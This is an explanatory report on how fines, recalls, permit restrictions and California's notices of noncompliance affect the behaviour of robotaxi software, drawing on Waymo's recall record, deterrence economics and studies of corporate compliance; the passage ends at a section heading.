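# Sanctions on AI developers: which ones change how deployed systems behave

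## How driverless cars are controlled, updated and regulated

A driverless car steers, accelerates and brakes under computer control, with nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system, or ADS. The main commercial use so far is the robotaxi, which passengers hail through an app. Robotaxis have to obey traffic law, and when they break it, regulators can act only against the company. American authorities have cited robotaxi companies, investigated their software and barred their cars from certain roads. This record is relevant to the wider question of which penalties on a developer change how an AI system behaves after it breaks a rule.

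Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American operator. In November 2026 it filed two recalls (formal declarations of a safety defect) that appear to cover its entire fleet. The fleet had 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Bloomberg estimated that San Francisco had more than 1,200 of its cars and Los Angeles more than 900 (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), so roughly half the fleet drives under California's rules.

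Tesla's scale is harder to judge. Texas had 1,507 driverless Teslas on its register in mid-November 2026, against 1,321 Waymo cars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), but a registered car need not be carrying passengers. Mileage is probably a better guide. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Waymo still drove about seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla. Tesla's total passed 10 million miles in December, against more than 200 million for Waymo, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that Tesla had not made clear whether its figure includes supervised driving. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has a Nevada permit for up to 1,000 vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026), but that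 is a limit, not the size of its fleet. The International Energy Agency put the world's commercial robotaxi fleet at about 8,000 after 2025, as cited by Salvador (2026) in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*.

### From sensor data to driving

Waymo breaks the driving task into steps that most other designs share in some form. Before starting service in a new area, the company maps it down to lane markers, curbs and crosswalks, and each car then finds its position by matching sensor readings against the map. On the road, the first step is perception, in which software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify surrounding objects, such as cyclists and red lights. In the prediction step, the software estimates several paths that each nearby road user might take. In the planning step, it computes the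 car's trajectory, meaning its exact route, lane and speed over the next moments. The software repeats this cycle many times a second.

When a school bus stops with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, a driverless car's perception system has to detect the bus, the lights and the arm. Its prediction system has to estimate what the bus and any children nearby will do, and its planning system has to keep the car still until the arm folds back. An error at any of these steps can lead to the same offense, and a police officer at the roadside cannot tell which step failed.

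Learned models now do most of this work. Their behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, which are set by training on examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that the company adapts to driving, to simulation and to the grading of driving. The large versions are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their output and installs those. The grading model, which Waymo calls the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behavior, trains the driving model on them, and tests the result in simulation before release. Waymo repeats this process whether or not a regulator has complained, so it is hard to attribute a particular improvement to a particular sanction.

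Waymo's cars combine written rules with learned models. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer of software in the car checks every trajectory that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a trajectory breaks one. Waymo describes this checking layer as itself AI-based, so the rules and the learned models are not fully separate. For unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, the company adds a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. This model is too slow to control the car, so it passes hints to the faster software. One of the two November recalls concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, but whether the vision-language model was at fault is not public.

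Some of Waymo's competitors rely more heavily on a single "end-to-end" model that turns sensor data into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president with a commercial interest in the question, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this adds risk. The design matters for enforcement because a system with fewer separate parts presumably gives engineers fewer places to correct a single behavior without retraining the whole system.

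### One release for the whole fleet

Waymo owns its cars and sends them software in numbered or dated releases. Cars of the same hardware generation run the same release, except briefly while a new one is rolled out in stages. Unlike one human driver's misunderstanding of the school-bus law, a fault in a release is therefore present in every car that runs it.

The clearest case is the recall that Waymo filed in December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The automated driving system already had features to keep it from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and these had no fault until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed their inputs. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as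 an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. All 3,067 cars with the release had the fault, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Engineers call this a regression, a fault that an update introduces or brings back.

Waymo used the same channel to send the correction. On October 30, 2025, it decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and the fix reached every affected car between November 5 and 17. A population of human drivers could not change its habits in under two weeks. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to the agency had occurred after November 17, 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

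Cars that share software also fail together. When much of San Francisco lost power on December 20, 2025, and traffic signals went dark, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and were once on hold for 53 minutes. These figures come from a legislative background paper, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

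### Four places where behavior can change

A company that wants its cars to stop doing something can intervene in four places:

1. The learned model. Engineers retrain it, which means changing its parameters with new data or new objectives.
2. A written rule or priority, such as a lower speed limit in a given situation, or an instruction that staying put for a school bus outranks keeping out of its way.
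3. The operating scope, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the system may run. Engineers call it the operational design domain. Draft wording from the California DMV (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, builds it into the definition of an autonomous test vehicle, which has to drive itself only within that domain.
4. Staff procedures, including what employees do when a car gets stuck.

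Waymo made changes in at least three of these places after its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. Five such events happened in Phoenix on April 19, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo first restricted freeway driving, which changed the cars' operating scope. A software update that began on June 16 gave construction zones a higher priority relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to spot planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these events and changes, and also lists "software updates that improve the recognition of freeway construction zones". Better recognition suggests that Waymo retrained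 a perception model, but the company does not mention retraining, and engineers might get the same effect by adjusting a detection threshold.

In both the flood and freeway cases, Waymo restricted how its cars operated before it updated their software. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded road it could not cross, and the company made operational changes the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo was still developing the permanent software fix and was using tighter weather limits and refreshed maps in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In the freeway case, the first software update came four weeks after the May restriction.

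California's rules distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, which outsiders often confuse. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and may set it a new goal, but does not steer. Waymo says its staff are remote assistants. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. At that ratio, a citywide blackout could plausibly overwhelm the staff.

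Bad advice from remote staff can also cause a violation. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American operators in February 2026, says remote staff give approvals and clarifications when the ADS meets a confusing situation. Every company told the senator that its system would ignore dangerous advice, but his office said a federal crash-safety investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If the doubt is justified, some violations can't be prevented by improving the model and require better staff training instead.

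### Who holds which power

In the United States, the states and the federal government share authority over driverless cars. States traditionally license drivers and regulate how people drive, while the federal government regulates vehicles. An automated driving system (ADS) is both the driver and a part of the vehicle.

In California, the DMV issues permits for driverless cars. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy its cars commercially. Until 2026 the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. Rules that the state adopted in April 2026 let it impose narrower sanctions by limiting a company's fleet size or the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Paid rides also need approval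 from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, a run of incidents led the DMV to negotiate a 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. The CPUC also collects ride data, which show that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026 (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

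NHTSA has authority over vehicle design and safety defects nationwide, and it can treat repeated traffic violations as a possible defect. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that the agency was examining the system's "ability to follow traffic safety laws concerning school buses". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body, investigates accidents and publishes findings and recommendations, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

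The freeway problem came back in the autumn of 2026. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". The two federal recalls followed days later, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo voluntarily took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country. Rivers reported at the end of November that this withdrawal was still the only remedy for the closed-lane defect.

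Local police are the first to see most violations but have had the fewest ways to respond. An ordinary traffic ticket goes to a driver, who pays a fine and loses the license after enough violations. When a car had no driver, California officers had no one to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to issue the manufacturer a form of citation called a notice of noncompliance. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that state officials presented the change as closing a long-standing gap. The gap was never uniform across the country; Waymo had already counted twelve citations for the school-bus fault in the autumn of 2025.

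Naming the company as the recipient of a fine solves only the administrative problem of where to send it. A human driver who is fined can decide to drive more carefully, but Waymo's cars will drive exactly as before until someone at the company changes the model, a rule, the operating scope or the work of the staff.

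## How a penalty can change what software does

A sanction on a robotaxi company can change how its cars drive by punishing violations so the company avoids them (deterrence), stopping the cars from driving (incapacitation), revealing a fault (information), or legally requiring the company to fix the fault (compelled repair). One sanction often works in several of these ways at once, so a regulator who wants to repeat a success needs to know which of them produced it.

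### Deterrence, incapacitation, information and compelled repair

Deterrence depends on what the company expects. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes general deterrence, in which companies comply because they fear a first punishment, from specific deterrence, in which a company complies because its last punishment hurt. Both assume that someone at the company knows, or could find out, how to prevent the violation.

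Incapacitation takes away the opportunity to offend. Taking away a robotaxi's permit keeps it from running red lights, just as prison keeps a burglar from breaking into houses. This works immediately, even if the regulator doesn't understand the fault. But it doesn't change the software, so the violations will resume when the permit is restored unless engineers have fixed the fault.

A company can learn about a fault from an inspection, a warning letter or a traffic ticket, and the effect of this information is easily mistaken for deterrence. If a company repairs a fault a week after its first fine, it may have acted because of the money, or because it hadn't known about the fault before. In the second case, a ticket without a fine would have worked as well, and doubling the fine would achieve nothing. The regulator can also learn from tickets, and may see a pattern across many of them that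 no single police officer could.

Compelled repair requires a company to fix its software whether or not it thinks the fix is worth the money. The main American form is the recall. Courts can also issue injunctions, which order someone to do or stop doing something. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) warns that ordering a robot to abstain from a behavior "won't be trivial in many cases", and that ordering it to take positive action may be even harder. Part of the difficulty is presumably in translating a legal order into software. "Do not pass a stopped school bus" is clear to a human driver, but an engineer has to decide how confident a school bus detection must be before the car responds to it, and what the car should do when a police officer waves it past.

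### When a repair is worth its cost

The standard model of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and resources. The expected value of an offense is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, Y is the gain from the offense, and U is the value the person places on a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to comparing the gain with the expected penalty, p × f. Suppose that parking illegally is worth $5 to a driver, who has a 5% chance of an $80 ticket. The expected penalty is $4, so the driver parks.

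For such a person, halving p and doubling f does not change the deterrent, but it saves public money because police and courts are expensive, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker noted, however, that people with judicial experience generally think the probability of punishment matters more than its size. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of regulatory compliance, describes the evidence as mixed, with data on general crime leaning toward that view. Driverless cars add two reasons to favor a high p. Their logs make violations easy to detect, at least for whoever can read them, and each detected violation gives engineers a recording to work from, which a larger fine does not.

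Becker's offender decides about each offense separately. A robotaxi company instead decides whether to repair a fault that will otherwise go on producing violations. If it cares only about profit, it will repair the fault when

T × (n × p × f + b + h) > C + T × k

The left side is the cost of leaving the fault in place, and the right side is the cost of repairing it. The table uses invented values for a fleet whose cars sometimes make an illegal turn at one type of intersection.

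| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Months the fault would last, counted from the day a repair could reach the cars | 20 |
| n | Violations per month | 200 |
| p | Probability that a violation leads to a fine | 2% |
| f | Fine | $500 |
| b | Business lost per month because of the fault | $3,000 |
| h | Expected liability per month (a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 million claim) | $5,000 |
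| C | One-time cost of engineering and testing the repair | $150,000 |
| k | Performance lost elsewhere per month, such as slower trips | $4,000 |

The fault costs the company $10,000 a month, of which $2,000 is expected fines and the rest is lost business and liability. Over the fault's remaining life, that comes to $200,000. The repair costs $230,000, so the company does not make the repair. The repair would pay for itself if the fine rose above $875, or if the police penalized more than 3.5% of violations instead of 2%. But if the company planned to replace the whole system in ten months, even a $1,500 fine would not be enough, because the savings would end before they covered the cost of the repair.

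Suppose the company could also route its cars around these intersections. Rerouting costs $10,000 to set up and $6,000 a month in longer trips, for a total of $130,000. The company would do this even at the original $500 fine. A higher fine would not make it switch to the software repair, because both remedies end the violations and so save the same amount in fines. Raising the fine makes the company more likely to adopt some remedy, but it strengthens the case for repairing the software over rerouting only if the repair prevents more violations.

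Growth can make repairing the software cheaper than rerouting. If the fleet quadruples and all the monthly figures rise with it, rerouting costs $490,000 over twenty months and the repair costs $470,000, because the company pays the $150,000 for engineering only once, regardless of fleet size. On these assumptions, a fast-growing company has a stronger reason to repair its software than a small one, whatever the regulator does.

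### What differs from a human driver

Becker's model describes a person who can weigh a penalty and then act differently, which an automated driving system cannot do. *Liability for Robots* says the basic problem in regulating robots is that they don't respond to threats of legal liability. It also notes that human drivers can take precautions or evasive action when a tire blows, while the owner of a self-driving car can do little about defective code.

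License points have no direct equivalent for robotaxis either. Points against one car would mean little, since the others in its fleet run the same software. The closest equivalent is a record of violations against the company's permit, and a regulator would have to decide how many are too many for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

On the other hand, a single software release can correct the whole fleet. The cars also record what their sensors detected and what the software did, whereas a human driver may not remember a violation or may lie about it.

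A driver who is fined can slow down immediately, but a company has to find the fault, design a change and test it. The violations continue until it finishes, unless it restricts the cars. The company will pay fines for violations during this period whether or not it repairs the fault, so those fines cannot make the repair worthwhile, though they might make the company work faster. T in the formula therefore starts only when a repair could reach the cars.

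A software repair also has narrower effects than a person's change of heart. A driver ticketed for passing a school bus may become more careful around children generally. A repair affects only the behavior the engineers meant to change and any they changed by accident.

### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed ten private centers for twenty weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four were the control group. The six centers withdrew the fine at the start of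 week 17.

Late pickups rose. These averages come from the study's figures for each center:

| Late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centers | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that guilt had restrained parents, who saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The second is that the fine showed parents how lenient the center was. The contract did not specify what happened to late parents, so they might have feared something serious, such as the center expelling their child. The small fine gave them reason to think that nothing worse would follow. This also explains why they kept arriving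 late after the fine ended, since they still believed the center was lenient.

The result may not be robust. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to online survey participants and found that a fine reduced how late they expected to be. They found no sign of the proposed shift in moral attitudes. However, their participants were predicting their behavior in an imagined situation, while the Haifa parents were actually late. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The fine in their study was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels and an Israeli parking fine of 75 shekels.

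The guilt explanation probably applies only weakly to a company, which has no feelings to lose and routinely weighs costs against benefits. Its engineers may want the cars to obey the law for its own sake, but a finance department that budgets for tickets could weaken that motive. The information explanation applies more easily. If a company pays the same small fine every month and nothing else happens, it learns what violations cost and can plan for that expense. Waymo's parking fines in San Francisco are an obvious place to look for this effect. It should be weaker where the company knows that a regulator can restrict its permit, or where penalties rise with each violation.

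Psychological research that Gneezy and Rustichini review found that punishment works best when it is certain and immediate, and that the behavior tends to return when the punishment stops. Software, by contrast, forms no association between a fine and the act it punishes, so immediacy matters only for the people who will make the repair. The repair also lasts after the penalty ends, until a later release undoes it.

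### Do fines reduce repeat violations by companies?

*Sanctioning corporate crime* examined fines on the 50 American companies with the highest revenue from 2016 to 2020. It found about twelve violations per company per year, and every company was a repeat offender. Companies of this size have many sites and many chances to break a rule, and nobody knows how often they would have done so without the fines, so these findings do not show that fines fail.

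Reviews that pool many studies find that punitive sanctions have weak effects on corporate compliance. In the review by Simpson and colleagues, ten comparisons of companies gave an average correlation of 0.083 between punitive sanctions and compliance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18, which includes zero. Combinations of different kinds of sanction did slightly better, at 0.114, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey 2016) drew on 58 studies and likewise found a consistent effect only for combinations. Based on the Simpson review, the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website rates corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective". That rating seems too strong, because most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies, which cover very different offenses, and few of the studies followed the same companies over time.

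Penalties appear more effective in research on a single, well-measured violation. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses monthly reports of river discharges from 217 American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. An additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

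These mills are probably the closest parallel to robotaxi fleets, since both produce regular records of a narrow kind of violation. But the study treats the mills' violations as mostly deliberate, the result of choices about production and maintenance, while a robotaxi company may not know that its software has a fault. Many companies can also learn from one fine in a state with many mills, whereas only a few companies operate robotaxis. In later work on water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators, because regulators seldom have to carry out a threat against a company that rarely offends.

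Workplace safety research suggests that the size of the penalty matters. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) reports that high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not. Inspections that ended in an order to fix something also worked better than those without one, which lends some support to compelled repair. After inspections, repeat violations became rarer in companies with 250 or more employees but more common in those with up to 20. An earlier review, the Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015), found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without them do not.

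Publicity can add to the effect of a fine. When the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about large penalties, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to a research summary from the American Economic Association. In the formula above, publicity raises b, the business a company loses because of the fault.

A penalty in one state does not always improve a company's behavior in others. *The impact of information frictions within regulators* found that firms caught breaking safety rules in one state later committed fewer violations there and more in other states. A robotaxi company that fixes its software is less able to limit the improvement to one state, because the same release normally runs in every city. But it could still restrict its cars only in the state that complained.

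A fine also falls on the company rather than on the managers who could prevent the next one. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company whose misconduct stays profitable after fines, so that shareholders see them as a "cost of doing business". If the government raises the fine, shareholders can restore the manager's incentive to offend by changing the manager's pay, for example by granting more stock. This can cancel much or even all of the benefit of the higher fine. In the model, discounts for companies that report themselves can also increase total harm, because they make misconduct more profitable. This is a problem for regulators of driverless cars, who have good reason to reward honest reporting because they depend heavily on companies' own logs. But the model is theoretical and concerns misconduct that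 a company chooses, so it applies better to a known fault left in place than to one nobody has found.

### From violation to lasting change

However a sanction works, a lasting change in the cars' behavior requires seven steps:

1. **Detection.** Someone notices the violation. It may be a police officer, a passenger, a camera on a school bus or the company's own staff searching the logs.
2. **Attribution.** The company or an investigator establishes that the ADS was driving, which software release it was running, and whether remote staff had given it advice.
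3. **Finding the cause.** Engineers replay the logs and work out what went wrong, for instance whether the software failed to see a stop arm or saw it and drove on.
4. **Remedy.** The company changes the model, a rule, the operating scope or staff procedures.
5. **Validation.** Engineers test whether the change ends the violation and whether it causes a regression somewhere else.
6. **Release.** The company sends the new software to the fleet, usually in stages, or puts the new limits and procedures into effect.
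7. **Check for recurrence.** Someone counts violations of the same kind after the release and compares them with exposure, the number of occasions on which they could have happened. Ten violations in 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses are much worse than ten in 4,000.

A citation helps with detection and sometimes with attribution. If an office clerk pays it as a routine bill and no engineer looks at the log, the process ends there. Deterrence matters most between the third and fourth steps, when the company understands the fault and has to decide whether a remedy is worth its cost. It can also give the company a reason to look for faults. Compelled repair takes the decision about a remedy away from the company but does not make testing faster, and a tight deadline may increase the risk of a regression. Incapacitation prevents further violations while engineers work through the steps,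 but it does not complete any of them. Waymo completed the first six steps for its school-bus fault within three months of the release that introduced it. The inquiry that federal regulators opened a year later concerns the seventh step.

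## Citations and fines issued to the company

When a driverless car runs a red light in California, its manufacturer can receive an official notice but no fine. The company is fined if the car parks in a space meant for tour buses, but it doesn't have to explain or correct the mistake. Waymo is subject to both kinds of citation, so its record gives a rough idea of how fines and notices can each change the way its cars behave.

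### How the notice of noncompliance works

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They let it go because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", as AP reported, and told the company about the "glitch". California's legislature had passed a remedy the year before, Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), but it could not take effect until the DMV had written regulations. Since July 1, 2026, the procedure has been as follows:

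1. A police officer who sees a driverless car break the state Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance may issue a notice of noncompliance. It names the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the license plate. The officer also has to confirm that the ADS was driving.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.
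3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer thought the driving put someone at risk and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident. It can demand sensor data, camera footage, and the steering and braking commands that the ADS issued.
5. The DMV can also ask for a list of all incidents of the same type, the software version involved, and what the company has done to prevent another one.
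6. The DMV decides whether to act against the company's permit.

The California DMV's regulation sets out most of these steps. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that reports a notice late, according to its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). "Manufacturer" here means the maker of the driving technology, so notices for Waymo's Jaguars go to Waymo.

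The notice differs most from a traffic ticket at the fifth step. After an illegal turn, the DMV can ask Waymo how many similar turns its cars made that month, and Waymo can search its logs for the answer, so one officer's observation can lead to a count for the whole fleet. A court that fines a driver for an illegal turn has no reason to ask how many similar turns the driver made.

The regulation does not list ordering a company to rewrite its software among the DMV's powers. A DMV spokesman said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that the department would determine "what remediation, if any, is required", and that it could restrict or suspend a permit if a company could not correct a problem or kept repeating it. A restriction can limit the fleet, where it drives or its operating hours, or require a person in the car again. The company chooses how to fix the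 fault, but to have the restriction lifted, it must show the DMV data on the fix, and the DMV decides whether the fix is good enough.

The procedure has a weak point after traffic stops because the DMV receives the notice only from the company that committed the violation. California State Assembly staff pointed out that police had no clear way to check that a notice had arrived. When there is no stop, the officer sends the DMV a copy directly, which avoids the problem. Deliberate concealment seems unlikely, since a company would be risking its permit to hide one traffic violation, but a paper notice could plausibly get lost in an empty car.

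A notice carries no fine. The Assembly's staff found "no specified penalties" and thought it unclear what the DMV would do after receiving a notice. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the notices issued so far, though the California DMV should have one. The DMV listed notices among the measures that would replace its older reports on test cars, and companies had to begin reporting monthly on August 26, 2026 (California DMV, 2026). It is also unclear whether notices played any part in the DMV's freeway restriction of November 11, which *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) attributed to vehicles repeatedly entering construction zones.

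### Why California chose a notice over a ticket

Assemblymember Phil Ting's original version of AB 1777 would have had police ticket the manufacturer in traffic court, as they would a driver. The Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, opposed this. In a letter to the Senate, its governmental affairs director, Jasperson (2024), called the plan "not operationally viable" because traffic courts and their penalties exist to deal with individuals. A court can suspend the license of a driver who ignores a ticket, or garnish the driver's wages, but neither method clearly applies to a manufacturer. Jasperson also predicted that tickets for the same fault would pile up in court until the company fixed it, and that the company might hear about the fault later than it would through an administrative process.

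Assemblymember Phil Ting changed the bill on August 23, 2024, and the Council dropped its opposition five days later. He told Mission Local that tickets would have become a cost of doing business for companies that large, and that a company has no license points to lose. "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies," he said. He wanted the DMV to find out what was going wrong on the streets. Ting's office (2024) added that with enough data the DMV could adjust a company's permit. Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and a frequent critic of robotaxis, was disappointed by the change but saw some progress, because the state would get data that the industry had kept secret.

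The Teamsters union was less forgiving and called the result "unequal enforcement", according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. Peter Finn, one of its vice presidents, said that ordinary Californians would also like to get "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". The objection isn't wrong just because the union represents commercial drivers, whose jobs robotaxis threaten.

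The objection is partly about fairness and partly about effectiveness. It does seem unfair that a taxi driver pays for an illegal U-turn and Waymo doesn't, but a fine could fix that without changing how Waymo's cars drive. On effectiveness, the best evidence for the Teamsters is probably Shimshack and Ward's finding that paper mills responded to fines but not to formal notices. However, the mills mostly knew what they were doing, and a notice is more useful to a company that is unaware of a fault.

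The arguments against tickets apply mainly to certain kinds of fines. Jasperson's letter gives good reasons not to fine manufacturers in traffic court, but the legislature could have let the DMV impose fines itself. Ting's argument about the cost of doing business applies to small, flat fines, but it is much weaker against a fine that doubles each time the same fault recurs, because a company could not budget for that as easily.

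The regulation also doesn't specify how many notices lead to a restriction, so a company has to guess how much each one matters. This might make a cautious company more careful. But if the DMV receives a few hundred notices and does nothing, companies may conclude, like the parents in Haifa, that nothing worse will follow.

Arizona and Texas, by contrast, changed their laws so that police can cite robotaxis, Jalopnik reports, and an officer can choose between a ticket and a warning, as with a human driver. Comparing these states with California would be useful if all three published citations for moving violations along with the miles driven. Some authorities were already citing Waymo in 2025, when the company counted twelve citations for its school-bus fault, but that is far too few to compare different kinds of enforcement.

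### Parking fines in San Francisco

The record of parking tickets is much longer. They apply to the car and its owner, so it has never mattered whether anyone was driving. The California DMV describes the new notice as a process for moving violations, so cities presumably still handle ordinary parking tickets.

San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, with fines totaling $65,065. From January 2025 to mid-July 2026, it gave the company 8,309 tickets, with fines totaling $957,008. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports these figures from city records. It also reports that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. The rates in the table are calculated from these figures.

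| | 2025 | January 1 to July 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parking tickets | 4,178 | 4,131 |
| Tickets per week | 80 | 145 |
| Bay Area fleet | 800 | 1,200 |
| Tickets per car per year | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Average fine (both periods together) | $115 | $115 |
| Fines per car per day | $1.65 | $1.98 |

Parking tickets per Waymo car rose by about a fifth, which suggests that the fines were not getting the company to park legally. In early 2025, after the first wave of tickets, a Waymo spokesman had said that the company was trying to upgrade its cars "to better avoid parking citations", according to InsideEVs.

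The fleet figures are the least certain part of this calculation. They cover the whole Bay Area, while the tickets come only from the city of San Francisco, and nobody outside the company knows how many cars work in the city on a given day. If most of the added cars went to the suburbs, tickets per car in the city rose by more than a fifth. The 1,200 figure also dates from the end of the period or later, when the fleet was probably larger than its average for the first half of the year. With an average of 1,000 cars, the 2026 rate would be 7.5 tickets per car.

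Other errors could instead make Waymo's parking look worse than it was. Exposure should be measured by how often a car stops at a curb, and busier cars stop more often. Parking officers may also have become quicker to ticket robotaxis. Either could explain a rise of a fifth, so the records don't show that Waymo's parking got worse, but they do make it hard to believe that 8,309 fines improved it much.

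Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) notes that legal curb space is scarce in the busiest parts of San Francisco. A car dropping off a passenger at Fisherman's Wharf on a summer afternoon may have no legal place to stop nearby, even with a human driver. Comparing Waymo's tickets per drop-off with those of taxis would show how many result from scarce curb space and how many from the software.

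But a shortage of curb space doesn't excuse all of the tickets. Waymo's cars sometimes park on the street between rides if they are far from a company lot, and a car with no passenger can park somewhere else. InsideEVs describes a parking officer who found a Waymo car in a street-cleaning zone, honked at it twice, and left a $96 ticket when it didn't move.

### Whether it pays to park illegally

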